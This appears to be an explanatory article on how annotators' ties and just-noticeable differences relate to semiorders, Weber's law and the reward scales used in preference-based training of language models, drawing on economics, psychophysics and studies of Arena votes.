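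So far a JND has been a sharp boundary, but Argenziano and Gilboa note that psychologists usually define it as the smallest increase that a person detects at least 75% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a reward margin of log 3, or about 1.1. A stricter standard, such as 90%, gives a larger threshold and a semiorder with fewer strict preferences, all of which also hold under the 75% standard. Graded labels can be nested in the same way, with every "much better" judgment also counting as "better". *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* calls such a nested pair of semiorders homogeneous if the orders derived from them never rank two options in opposite ways. A single score can then rank the options for both labels. As the standard falls towards 50%, the threshold shrinks towards zero, so counting thresholds measures reward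 differences more finely.

### One person's JND and another's

Counting thresholds measures each annotator's preferences in that annotator's own JNDs, and some annotators notice smaller differences than others. Economists have long debated whether one person's JND can be treated as equal to another's, because a common unit would let them add up gains and losses across people. In 1881 Edgeworth proposed that it could: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

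The proposal matches some common intuitions. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a disabled driver may notice every hundred metres between a parking space and a door, while another driver may not. A starving person notices the first dollar of daily spending, but somebody who spends $500 a day would probably not notice one more. Giving the closer parking space or the dollar to the person who notices the difference produces more JNDs.

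Economists have derived the proposal from axioms in two ways. In 1975, Ng started from a majority principle: if nobody prefers y to x, and at least half the people prefer x to y, then x is better for society. (The exact wording adds a small condition when the number of people is odd.) Argenziano and Gilboa start from an axiom called Consistency. When only one person's consumption changes, society prefers the change if that person does, and is indifferent if that person is.

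Consistency sounds modest, but it fixes how much each person counts. Suppose a change raises one person's utility by exactly one JND, the largest change that the person does not notice. Society must be indifferent to it as well, but must have a preference about anything larger. The change therefore raises the social score by exactly one social threshold. Since this holds for every person from any starting point, moving in whole JNDs gives

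social score = c + δ₀ × (u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ)

where uᵢ and δᵢ are person i's utility and threshold, δ₀ is society's threshold and c is a constant. Someone with a small threshold gets a large weight. The formula holds exactly only between outcomes that differ by a whole number of JNDs for each person. For other outcomes, the theorem guarantees only that the social score rises continuously with each person's utility.

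Argenziano and Gilboa call this weighted utilitarianism, while Ng calls the earlier result unweighted. In a later reply, Ng explains that the two results agree because the weights disappear once everyone's utility is measured in JNDs. Ng also points out that Consistency assumes people care only about their own consumption. If my neighbour envies my new car, their utility falls even when their consumption is held fixed. Ng suggests holding other people's utility fixed instead, though consumer choices alone would then no longer supply all the necessary data. Ng adds that even for private goods, market data are usually too coarse to measure JNDs, so researchers may need experiments.

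The two sides also disagree about losses too small to notice. Suppose everyone gives one cent to the same person, who becomes rich while no donor notices the loss. Treating each loss as zero would repeat the mistake of treating each tied pair of coffee cups as equal. Repeating the scheme with a different recipient each time could produce a cycle of social preferences. Consistency avoids the problem because it does not apply when other people's consumption changes. Argenziano and Gilboa object that a transfer between two people would count as an improvement under the majority principle if only the recipient noticed it. Ng replies that it would also count as an improvement under their own sum of utilities, and that the majority principle does not support the scheme with many donors, because only one person gains noticeably.

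A more serious objection is that someone can notice a difference without caring about it or deserving to benefit from it. Argenziano and Gilboa raise this objection themselves, using the example of two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. A connoisseur notices many more JNDs between them than a novice does, so counting JNDs gives the better bottle to the connoisseur. This seems especially unfair if the connoisseur acquired a refined palate by being rich enough to drink good wine.

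They answer by adding time to the model. A novice who drinks some good wine now may become more sensitive to it, and so gain more JNDs later. Maximizing total JNDs may then require giving the novice some of the good wine at the start. The objection largely survives, because this changes the verdict only if the novice can learn, and it favours the novice for the sake of future JNDs, whereas the original complaint was about fairness. Ng attributes the main resistance to a wish to give extra weight to people who are badly off. Ng considers this double counting, because an extra dollar already brings a poor person more utility than a rich one. But that reply works only if the utilities measure what matters, and the wine example casts doubt on that.

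The same distinction affects how developers could combine annotators' scores. If they divide each annotator's scores by that person's threshold, the annotators who notice the smallest differences will have the most influence. That is reasonable when everyone is estimating the same thing, such as the accuracy of a translation, because annotators who notice smaller differences provide more information about it. It is much harder to justify when annotators want different things from a model, since someone who misses small differences in prose may care just as much about the answer.

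## What an annotator means by a tie

So far, a tie has meant that an annotator's scores for two responses lie within one threshold of each other. People also record ties for other reasons, and some instructions allow this. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an AI judge is told to answer "D" if both outputs are equally good or if it cannot decide which is better. A developer who finds a "D" in the data cannot tell which reason applied.

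At least eight situations can produce the same label, and they have different implications for the reward margin d:

| What happened | What it implies for the margin |
|---|---|
| The annotator noticed no difference | d is probably small, in either direction |
| The annotator noticed a difference but thought it too small to matter | d is small, and the annotator knows its sign |
| The responses have equal value | d is zero |
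| Each response is better in a different way, and the annotator cannot weigh them up | No single margin describes the judgment |
| Both responses correctly answer an easy prompt | d is near zero, and both responses are good |
| Both responses fail | Both are bad, and d could be large |
| The annotator did not read them properly | Nothing |
| Annotators disagreed, and someone averaged their labels | d is positive for some people and negative for others |

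A tie justifies setting the margin to exactly zero only if the two responses have equal value. This is true of two copies of the same poem, but rarely of two different poems. An annotator may also mark a tie after noticing a difference, such as a missing comma in one of two long essays, and deciding that it is too small to matter. In this case the threshold for a tie is a matter of judgment, so new guidelines can change it. The annotator could still name the better essay if the form required it.

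In the model that Chen and colleagues use for "both are bad" votes, a voter rejects both answers when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

where q is the quality that the voter perceives and r is the quality the voter requires. If r is 5, answers with qualities of 4 and 1 fail just as surely as two answers with a quality of 4, so the vote puts no limit on the margin. Arena's votes are consistent with this. The rise in "both are bad" votes came almost entirely out of decisive votes, whose share fell by 1.62 percentage points a month for the same pairs of models. The simplest explanation is that voters began to reject pairs in which they would earlier have named a winner. Treating those votes as ties would pull together rewards that ought to stay apart.

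Careless ties are like the lapses that perception researchers allow for, which are responses that do not depend on what the person saw. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked people to judge the tilt of striped patterns. Allowing for lapses improved the fit in 14 of 34 sets of judgments. If lapses are equally common at every margin, developers can estimate how often annotators record careless ties by including some pairs with an obvious winner and counting the ties.

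### Do people perceive the differences they call ties?

An annotator who reports no difference may still have perceived one. Under threshold theory, people cannot perceive differences below a certain size, so an annotator forced to choose can only guess. Under signal detection theory, even the smallest difference affects the annotator's impression, but so does random noise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* distinguishes how well the evidence separates two possibilities (discriminability) from how cautiously a person responds to it (the criterion). Under this theory, a tie means the impression was too weak to meet the annotator's criterion for naming a winner.

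*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) combines noise with a region of indecision. Each of two stimuli produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer compares the difference between the impressions with two boundaries. The observer chooses one stimulus if the difference is above the upper boundary, chooses the other if it is below the lower boundary, and is undecided if it falls between them.

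Suppose the impression of each option has a standard deviation of 1, the better option is ahead by 1 on average, and the observer is undecided when the difference between the impressions falls between −1.5 and 1.5. The observer picks the better option 36% of the time, picks the worse one 4% of the time, and is undecided 60% of the time. In García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's model, an undecided observer who has to choose guesses. With no bias towards either answer, half of those guesses would be right. But an observer who could use which impression was stronger would be right in 66% of the undecided cases.

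In 1885, Peirce and Jastrow, in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, reported an experiment that can distinguish these possibilities. They took turns as the subject. A device made from a post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip, and an operator slightly increased and then decreased the pressure, or the reverse. Shuffled playing cards determined the order. The subject had to say which change came first and rate their confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant having no preference for either answer, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". These are the judgments that a modern form would probably record as ties:

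| Subject | Added weight | Judgments with zero confidence | Errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 15, 30 or 60 g | 706 | 270 | 62% |
| Jastrow | 15, 30 or 60 g | 1,123 | 340 | 70% |
| Jastrow | 5, 10 or 20 g | 1,560 | 522 | 67% |

Guessing would have produced about 1,700 errors in these 3,389 judgments, but Peirce and Jastrow made only 1,132. They were right two times in three, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry margin of log 2, or about 0.7. If ties between responses had the same margin, setting it to zero would matter a great deal. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, a margin of 0.7 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 1,000 in the best policy.

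Peirce and Jastrow also found that the number of errors at each weight was close to what random noise alone would produce, and concluded that psychologists should abandon the idea of a threshold. A threshold theorist could reply that the subjects perceived the difference in a third of these trials without noticing and guessed in the rest, which would also make them right two times in three. *When uncertain, does human self-motion decision-making fully utilize complete information?* makes a related distinction between using all the available information and merely doing better than chance. Under either account, people who report no preference can still have information about which option is better.

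There is also good evidence that people can shift the point at which they report uncertainty. When Jastrow switched to the lighter weights, the share of judgments with zero confidence rose from 57% to 93%. Smaller differences explain some of this rise, but his accuracy improved at the same time. Peirce and Jastrow attributed the loss of confidence to the lack of a recent large difference to compare with. An annotator who has just seen several lopsided pairs may also use the tie button differently from one who has seen only close pairs.

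In a message to a mailing list on hearing research, Watson (2007) described a more direct test from 1973. Listeners choosing between two alternatives could also answer "uncertain", and by changing the instructions, the experimenters got them to use that answer anywhere from never to 75% of the time. The listeners' ability to tell the alternatives apart stayed essentially the same. Instructions would be unlikely to have such a large effect if "uncertain" marked a fixed limit of perception. In preference data, the discrimination threshold δ is therefore better understood as a reporting criterion, and it may differ between two datasets even if the same people labelled both.

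Forced answers also reflect people's habits, so whether to force a choice is a separate question. In the experiment on striped patterns, participants judged whether a pattern pointed up or down relative to an imagined point on its right or its left. Switching sides reversed which answer matched which tilt, so Linares and colleagues could separate distorted perception from a habit of answering "up". They found distorted perception in 30 of 32 participants and a habitual answer in 15. Annotators could have a similar habit of choosing the response on the left. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recommend a third option because forced guesses mix such habits with what people perceive.

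*The Psychophysics of Movement*, an early work on measuring discrimination, gives the opposite advice. It recommends leaving out "doubtful" as an answer and recording the observer's confidence. Peirce and Jastrow's results show what this could add. They found that average confidence m roughly followed

m = c log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability of being right and c is a constant for each person. The logarithm is the Bradley-Terry margin, so average confidence was roughly proportional to the margin. This comes from two practised observers judging pressure, and confidence about prose may behave differently. Still, a form that randomizes the order of the responses and asks for both a choice and a confidence rating would retain information that a tie button discards.

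### How to test for incomparability

Annotators sometimes report a tie even though they see large differences between the options. Suppose one explanation of a tax rule is complete but dull, while another is lively but omits an exception, and the annotator cannot say which difference matters more. In the 2025 master's thesis *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi calls such options incomparable and labels them separately from indifference. Bianconi notes that two earlier systems counted indifference as half a win for each side but discarded incomparable pairs. Bianconi also describes another cause of incomparability, in which two stretches of chess play start from such different positions that comparing them makes little sense.

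One way to test for incomparability is to improve one option slightly. Suppose an annotator marks A and B as tied. An editor then corrects an error in A, and the annotator prefers the corrected version, A⁺, to A. If A and B had equal value, A⁺ would also be noticeably better than B. A tie between A⁺ and B therefore shows that A and B were not equal.

If an annotator prefers A⁺ to A but judges B tied with both, that doesn't show that A and B are incomparable. With a threshold of 1, scores of 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.2 for A⁺ produce exactly these judgments. A⁺ is 1.2 above A, so the annotator notices the improvement, but B is within 1 of both versions.

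A second correction, which turns A⁺ into A⁺⁺, makes the test much stronger. If the annotator prefers A⁺⁺ to A⁺ and A⁺ to A, but ties B with all three versions, the judgments contain the 3+1 pattern, which a semiorder excludes.

B could still have a larger threshold of its own. To rule this out, the editor can improve B as well. If A⁺ beats A and B⁺ beats B, but both versions of A tie with both versions of B, the judgments contain the 2+2 pattern, which separate thresholds cannot explain.

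One such pattern is weak evidence if the annotator is noisy. Suppose A and B are equally good, each correction adds 1 to the score, and the noise and boundaries are the same as in the earlier example of indecision. Even when the annotator notices both corrections, the four comparisons between versions of A and versions of B all end in ties about 18% of the time. Repeating the comparisons would help, because if a single score underlies the judgments, the annotator will choose A⁺ over B in 36% of repetitions and B over A⁺ in only 4%. If the two are incomparable, there is no reason to expect such a consistent advantage for A⁺.

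### More than one reward

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky described another way to compare options on several qualities. A judge first compares two options on the most important quality and considers the next quality only if the difference on the first is below a threshold. Tversky called the resulting preferences a lexicographic semiorder, because the judge takes the qualities in order, the way a dictionary sorts words letter by letter.

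Despite the name, such preferences need not form a semiorder. Suppose an annotator puts accuracy before readability and ignores differences in accuracy of up to 1:

| Response | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 1.6 | 1 |

The annotator prefers A to B and B to C because the first response in each pair is more readable and the difference in accuracy is too small to count. But C's accuracy is 1.6 higher than A's, so the annotator prefers C to A. The annotator records no ties, yet these preferences form a cycle that no single reward can reproduce.

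Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, turn this procedure into a statistical model. Each quality i has its own reward rᵢ, a threshold εᵢ and a number αᵢ that describes how consistent the judge is. The probability that x is significantly better than y on that quality is

σ(αᵢ (rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))

Swapping x and y in the formula gives the probability that y is significantly better, and the remaining probability is that of no significant difference. The qualities are compared in order, and response x wins overall if it is significantly better on the first quality that shows a significant difference. Hüyük and colleagues learn the rewards, their order and the thresholds from decisive judgments alone. One of their motivating examples is radiation therapy, where doctors want to destroy a tumour but limit the damage to the tissue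 around it.

Their model allows for ties, although they do not fit it to tie labels. A tie can occur only when none of the qualities shows a significant difference. If each of two qualities has a 40% chance of showing no significant difference, the chance of a tie is 16%. Under this model, a tie therefore suggests a small margin on every quality.

Bianconi's approach implies something different, because it doesn't rank the qualities. The thesis proposes several models that assign probabilities to four labels. In one of them, with margins d₁ and d₂ on two qualities, each label has a score:

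- First response wins: (d₁ + d₂)/√2
- Second response wins: −(d₁ + d₂)/√2
- Indifferent: a constant K
- Incomparable: |d₁ − d₂|/√2 − α, where α is another constant

The probability of each label is proportional to the exponential of its score. With K = 1 and α = 0, the model gives these probabilities:

| Margins d₁ and d₂ | First wins | Second wins | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
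| 0 and 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

If a form had a single tie button for both indifference and incomparability, the annotator would press it 65% of the time when the responses did not differ at all, and 91% of the time when each was much better than the other in a different respect. Someone who assumed that more ties meant smaller differences would wrongly conclude that the responses differed less in the second case.

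Separate labels help, but they make the model harder to fit. An "incomparable" label could mean that the first response is more accurate and less readable, or the reverse. Halfway between these two explanations, both margins are zero and the label should be very unlikely. The loss is therefore high between two regions where it is low, so training can settle on a poor solution. A convex loss would guarantee that every minimum is a global one, but Bianconi proves that the loss cannot be convex for any model that meets the thesis's conditions for a rational judge. In the thesis's experiments, however, good optimization methods usually found the best parameters.

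### Draws on easy prompts

Rating systems for language models often treat a tie between two models' responses as evidence that the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three Arena datasets: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 search agents and 30,000 of 17 models that interpret images. In each dataset, roughly 30–40% of the comparisons were ties.

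After a draw, a rating system normally moves the two models' ratings closer together. Suppose two models rated 1100 and 1000 draw under Elo, the system used in chess. The higher-rated model's expected score is 0.64, counting a draw as half a win. It scored 0.5, so its rating falls by 0.14 times a fixed step size, and the other model's rating rises by the same amount.

Tang and colleagues went through the comparisons in chronological order, using the current ratings to predict each win, loss or draw before updating the ratings. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, though they still predicted the draws. Average accuracy improved under all four rating systems, by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill.

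The absolute gains were small. For example, the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry ratings on the search data rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But the comparison favoured keeping draw updates. Each system predicted a draw when the two models' chances were close enough, and Tang and colleagues chose that cutoff using the version with draw updates. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference on average, so having fewer updates does not explain the gain. Prediction of draws also improved.

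The results count against treating a draw as evidence of equal ability, but they don't show that draws are uninformative. TrueSkill gained the least, perhaps partly because it already treats a draw as a difference in performance that falls within a margin, although it also tracks uncertainty in the ratings, which Elo does not.

To find what does predict a draw, Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 text comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity, on scales from 0 to 5. The risk ratio for a draw was 1.37 for the easiest prompts and 1.35 for the most objective ones, where 1 means no effect. Draws were less common on the most subjective prompts, and the other ratings made no significant difference. In the full set of 106,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on draws, except in the widest tenth of gaps, where the risk ratios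 were between 0.89 and 0.96.

Tang and colleagues suggest that most models can answer a very easy prompt, and that an objective one often leads both models to the same answer. Their draws probably include joint failures as well. Of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied in 2026, 18.7% were ordinary ties and 17.0% were "both are bad" votes. Their total, 35.7%, is in the middle of the range that Tang and colleagues report for draws. Counting both as draws could hide a link with prompt difficulty if easy prompts produce more ties between good answers and hard ones produce more joint failures.

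Two models with close ratings do not necessarily give close responses. Equally rated models may have different strengths, so one may solve a problem that the other fails, while a strong model and a weak one may both correctly name the capital of France. Ties are more common on easy and objective prompts, as we would expect if voters record ties when the responses themselves are close.

Ties could be only weakly linked to model ratings, even if voters record them only when two responses are close. Suppose the margin between two responses is the average gap between the models plus a prompt-specific difference with a standard deviation of 2, and voters record a tie whenever the margin is within 0.9 of zero. Equally good models will then tie on 35% of prompts, and models with an average gap of 1 will tie on 31%, which is 0.89 times as often.

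This is also compatible with *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which found more ties between evenly matched models. That analysis averaged many votes for each pair of models, which removes much of the variation between prompts, so even a small effect of the average gap can produce a clear correlation. A direct test would need several people to compare the same two responses. Arena's votes are poorly suited to this because visitors write their own prompts and almost every pair of responses gets a single vote.

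## Thresholds that grow with magnitude: Weber's law and reward scales

The coffee drinker's threshold has so far been half a cube of sugar, whether the cup contains one cube or five. A real drinker would probably notice a smaller change in the less sweet cup. Weber's law, which the physiologist Ernst Weber proposed in 1834, makes the just-noticeable difference (JND) a fixed fraction k of the magnitude S that a person starts from:

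ΔS = kS

If k is 0.1, someone holding a 1 kg weight notices an extra 100 g, but someone holding 10 kg needs an extra 1 kg to notice a difference. *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for neural networks, gives the example that people easily distinguish a 1 cm line from a 2 cm line but struggle to distinguish 100 cm from 101 cm. Weber's law also applies to numbers, which matters here because annotators may count things such as errors. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites a range of 0.10 to 0.25 for k when people compare numbers.

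### From equal steps to a logarithmic scale

In 1860 Gustav Fechner turned Weber's law into a scale of sensation by assuming that every JND adds the same amount. If k is 0.1, each JND multiplies the magnitude by 1.1, so the number of JNDs between S₁ and S₂ is

n = ln(S₂/S₁) / ln(1 + k)

An increase from 1 to 2 spans about 7.3 just-noticeable differences, while one from 10 to 11 spans one. Sensation on Fechner's scale therefore grows with the logarithm of the magnitude.

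Textbooks often derive the logarithm by integrating dS/(kS), which treats each JND as infinitely small. This gives 6.9 JNDs between 1 and 2 instead of 7.3. Under Weber's law the error is harmless, because it shrinks every count by the same 5%, but it can distort the scale if thresholds follow another rule. Since the 1870s, critics have accused Fechner of faulty mathematics and confusion about JNDs. The psychologists Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that the critics misread him, though they blame much of the misreading on his own explanations.

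The psychologist S. S. Stevens made a more basic objection in the 1950s. He asked people to rate how strong a stimulus felt, and found that the ratings followed a power of the magnitude, not its logarithm. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) gives exponents from 0.33 for the brightness of a small target to 3.5 for an electric shock to the fingertips. With an exponent of 3.5, doubling the shock multiplies the rating by about 11. If such ratings measure sensation, Fechner's assumption is false, because one JND feels much larger on a strong shock than on a weak one. Some researchers reply that ratings do not measure sensation.

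Weber's law holds only approximately and fails most clearly at low intensities. The meta-analysis *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* found rough agreement with the law on average but large differences between studies. Magnitude affected discrimination less than the law predicts in some studies and more in others, and in a few, animals found large magnitudes easier to tell apart than small ones. Zhou and colleagues allow for some of these departures with a threshold proportional to (S + d)ᵖ. Weber's law is the case where d is 0 and p is 1, and a positive d keeps the threshold above zero for very weak stimuli.

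### Which changing thresholds still give a semiorder

Suppose an annotator gives each response a positive value v and follows Weber's law. Response x beats y when

v(x) > (1 + k) v(y)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln v(x) > ln v(y) + ln(1 + k)

This is a semiorder with score ln v and a constant threshold of ln(1 + k), or about 0.095 when k is 0.1. Luce introduced semiorders in 1956, and *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) notes that he applied Weber's law to consumer choice that same year.

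Many other rules for the threshold δ(s) also produce a semiorder. Each option has an interval from its score s to s + δ(s). By Marcone's condition from earlier, the judgments form a semiorder if no option's interval lies strictly inside another's.

The threshold may therefore shrink as quality rises, as long as it does not shrink faster than the score rises. If it shrinks faster, the result may be only an interval order. For example, if D has a score of 5 and a threshold of 3, and A, B and C have scores of 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5 with thresholds of 0.5 each, then A beats B, B beats C, and D ties with all three.

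Such a sudden drop seems unlikely if the threshold depends only on quality. More plausibly, the threshold also depends on something else, such as length, as with the long technical answer in the earlier example. Equally good responses can then have different thresholds, so no transformation of the score will make the threshold constant.

### What compression does to training

If annotators follow Weber's law in v, a model with a constant threshold can match their judgments only with a compressed reward, which rises roughly as ln v. The Bradley-Terry model produces the same compression without any threshold. If annotators choose A over B with probability v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)), which depends only on the ratio of the values, the fitted reward is ln v plus a constant.

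The logarithm preserves order, so the response with the highest value also has the highest reward. A developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward loses nothing. Averages are different. Compare two policies, each of which is a gamble over responses:

| Policy | Values of its responses | Average value | Average of ln v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 4 | 4 | 1.39 |
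| Variable | 9 half the time, 1 half the time | 5 | 1.10 |

The variable policy is better on average by the annotators' own values, but training on the compressed reward favours the steady one.

Training involves such trade-offs because a model cannot improve everywhere at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Suppose a model can raise the value of one response from 1 to 2 or that of another from 10 to 12. The second improvement adds twice as much value, but it measures only 1.9 JNDs, compared with 7.3 for the first.

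The KL penalty introduces another distortion. The best policy multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(d/β), so the size of each margin matters as well as its sign. The table sets β to 1 and k to 0.1, and compares a reward equal to v with a reward measured in JNDs:

| Values of the two responses | Margin in value | Odds multiplied by | Margin in JNDs | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
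| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 1,440 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 22,000 | 7.3 | 1,440 |

Changing β cannot fix this, because it rescales every margin by the same factor. Whitfill and Slocum note that the penalty is equivalent to a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model. With the compressed reward, training uses more of the allowed movement to separate poor responses from each other and less to separate good ones.

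### Why comparisons cannot settle the scale

The compressed reward is a mistake if v is the true value, as we have assumed so far. But suppose one annotator, Ana, values responses at v and has a threshold of 10% of v, while another, Ben, values them at ln v and has a constant threshold of ln 1.1. They give the same answer for every pair, so we can't distinguish them from any set of comparisons. Yet Ana prefers the variable policy and Ben prefers the steady one, and the compressed reward is exactly right for Ben.

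Random errors in the judgments do not help either. Zhou and colleagues show that Weber's law is consistent with an average impression that grows as ln S with constant noise, and also with an average impression that grows in proportion to S with noise that grows equally fast. More generally, any smoothly increasing average impression μ(S) fits a measured sensitivity D(S) if the standard deviation of the noise is

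σ(S) = μ′(S)/D(S)

where μ′ is the slope of μ. A steeper scale with more noise produces the same errors as a flatter scale with less.

Zhou and colleagues observe that when people compare large differences, the results often fit a scale built by adding up small JNDs. If this also holds for text, graded labels would produce the same compressed scale, even though a label like "much better" describes a large difference.

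Absolute ratings seem to behave differently, and Zhou and colleagues treat them as a direct measure of the average impression. If they are, Stevens's ratings and Weber's law together imply that noise grows in proportion to the average rating. Green and Luce found this pattern in ratings of a tone's loudness, where the standard deviation was close to a fixed fraction of the mean over a wide range. Zhou and colleagues also used people's discrimination thresholds to predict their average ratings of sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and two kinds of loudness. A model with growing noise fitted best, but a model with constant noise generally fitted better than the two simpler models with growing noise. The evidence for growing noise is therefore suggestive and limited to simple sensations.

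In a related result, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always select the language model that a developer would most prefer. Adding ties to the wins makes it possible to measure distance in JNDs, but counting JNDs gives the right trade-offs only if every JND is worth the same, and Ana and Ben disagree about that assumption.

Settling the question requires a measure that doesn't come from the comparisons themselves. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The annotators valued replacing a non-answer about data structures with a full answer at 6.34, and getting a more formal and informative definition of the nuclear family at 0.13. Asking for a price added only about 6–10% to the time each judgment took.

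A model trained on these prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage was to be expected, because only the first model had seen prices during training. Nobody paid real money, and the method assumes that value is proportional to money.

Another measure is magnitude estimation, in which people choose their own numbers to compare each item with a fixed reference. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes a study that used this method to evaluate generated text. A developer could also ask annotators to choose between an assistant that always gives an answer worth 4 and one that gives answers worth 9 or 1 with equal probability. This choice would distinguish Ana from Ben directly, and training has to make the same kind of trade-off.

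### Merits and defects

Under Weber's law, the threshold grows with the amount being judged, so excellent responses are harder to tell apart only if annotators judge quality by an amount that increases as responses improve. For the coffee drinker, who dislikes sugar, quality increases as the amount of sugar falls, so the best cups are the easiest to tell apart. With k at 0.1, the drinker notices a difference of a tenth of a cube in a cup with one cube but needs a difference of about half a cube in a cup with five.

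Suppose a good response to a prompt should cover 50 points. An annotator might respond to the number of points covered (merits) or the number missing (defects). With k at 0.1, the two ways of counting give opposite predictions:

| Points covered | Points missing | JNDs if merits count | JNDs if defects count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 40 and 39 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 48 and 49 | 2 and 1 | 0.2 | 7.3 |

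An annotator who counts merits records a tie between the two excellent responses, while one who counts defects sees a large difference.

The effect on averages also reverses if the numbers for the steady and variable policies count defects. The steady policy then always leaves four defects, while the variable one leaves nine or one, with an average of five. The fitted reward is roughly −ln(defects), which averages −1.39 for the steady policy and −1.10 for the variable one, so training favours the variable policy even though it leaves more defects on average. If the counts themselves measure value, compression in merits leads to too much caution and compression in defects leads to too little.

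Weber's law cannot hold all the way to a perfect response, because going from one defect to none would span infinitely many JNDs. Adding a constant d to the defect count, as in the modified threshold rule with p equal to 1, makes that number finite. With d equal to 1, going from two defects to one spans 4.3 JNDs, and going from one to none spans 7.3.

Annotators also have to notice a defect before it can affect their judgment. A typo in a short letter is easy to spot, but finding a wrong date in a long technical answer may take an hour. The defects in strong models' responses are probably mostly hard to find, so these responses may still tie often even if annotators judge by defects. Annotators may tend to count merits in poems and stories and defects in translations and summaries, but this is a guess.

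### A threshold that follows the average

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a threshold that grows during training into simulated annotators. B-Pref is a benchmark for learning from comparisons between short clips of simulated robots. Because testing each method on real people would be slow, a program with access to the true reward plays the annotator. One version, called Equal, records a tie when the total rewards of two clips differ by less than

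δ = 0.1 × (H/T) × R

Here H is the number of time steps in a clip, T is the number in a full episode, and R is the current policy's average total reward per episode. The product (H/T) × R is the reward of a typical clip, so the threshold is a tenth of that. The program labels a tie as half a win for each clip.

The formula looks like Weber's law with k at 0.1, but the threshold depends on the policy's average and not on the clips in the pair. Suppose clips last 50 steps, episodes last 1,000, and the policy earns 400 per episode. A typical clip then earns 20 and the threshold is 2:

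| Clip rewards | Equal annotator | Weber's law with k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4.5 | Tie | The second wins |
| 38 and 41 | The second wins | Tie |

At any given time, the Equal annotator's judgments form a semiorder with a constant threshold. But if the policy improves to 800 per episode, the threshold rises from 2 to 4, and the clips worth 38 and 41 now tie. Because the training data include labels from before and after the change, no single threshold on the true reward fits them all.

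The Skip annotator discards a pair if even the better clip earns less than the same adaptive threshold, much as an Arena voter might reject two bad answers. Lee and colleagues made the threshold adaptive because reward scales differ between environments, which makes a fixed number hard to standardize, and they did not base it on measurements of people. On the difficult task of making a four-legged robot walk, the Equal and Skip annotators were more useful than one that always named the better clip, but this does not show that human thresholds follow the same formula.

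### The missing experiment on text

No published study appears to have measured whether the discrimination threshold for text grows with its quality. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) comes close with a "perceptibility threshold" for machine translation. When training raised an automatic score by 3.94 points for Traditional Chinese, the annotator preferred the new translations 68% of the time. For Turkish and Polish, where the gains were smaller, preferences were almost evenly split. But each language had one annotator and 50 sentences, and the study did not compare equal gains at different levels of quality.

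Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had AI judges compare pairs of texts that people had already rated. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that flipped counted as a tie. For school reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest. In 4% to 29% of groups of three texts, depending on the judge and the texts, two pairs tied and the third had a winner, while there were almost no cycles. A threshold would produce this pattern. However, Brocai and Becker grouped pairs by the gap between the two texts, not by their level of quality, so these results don't show whether the threshold grows with quality.

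Their scores for the reading passages come from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to teachers' comparisons. On such a scale, equal gaps already correspond to equal rates of agreement, so a threshold that grows with magnitude would not show up. Their student essays have separate marks from 1 to 6, which avoid this problem but are too coarse to locate a small threshold.

AI judges may not be good substitutes for people here. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* compared two language models and found that one behaved roughly as Weber's law predicts, with an estimated k of 0.20 and a wide confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.36. Absolute differences between numbers predicted the other model's answers better than ratios did.

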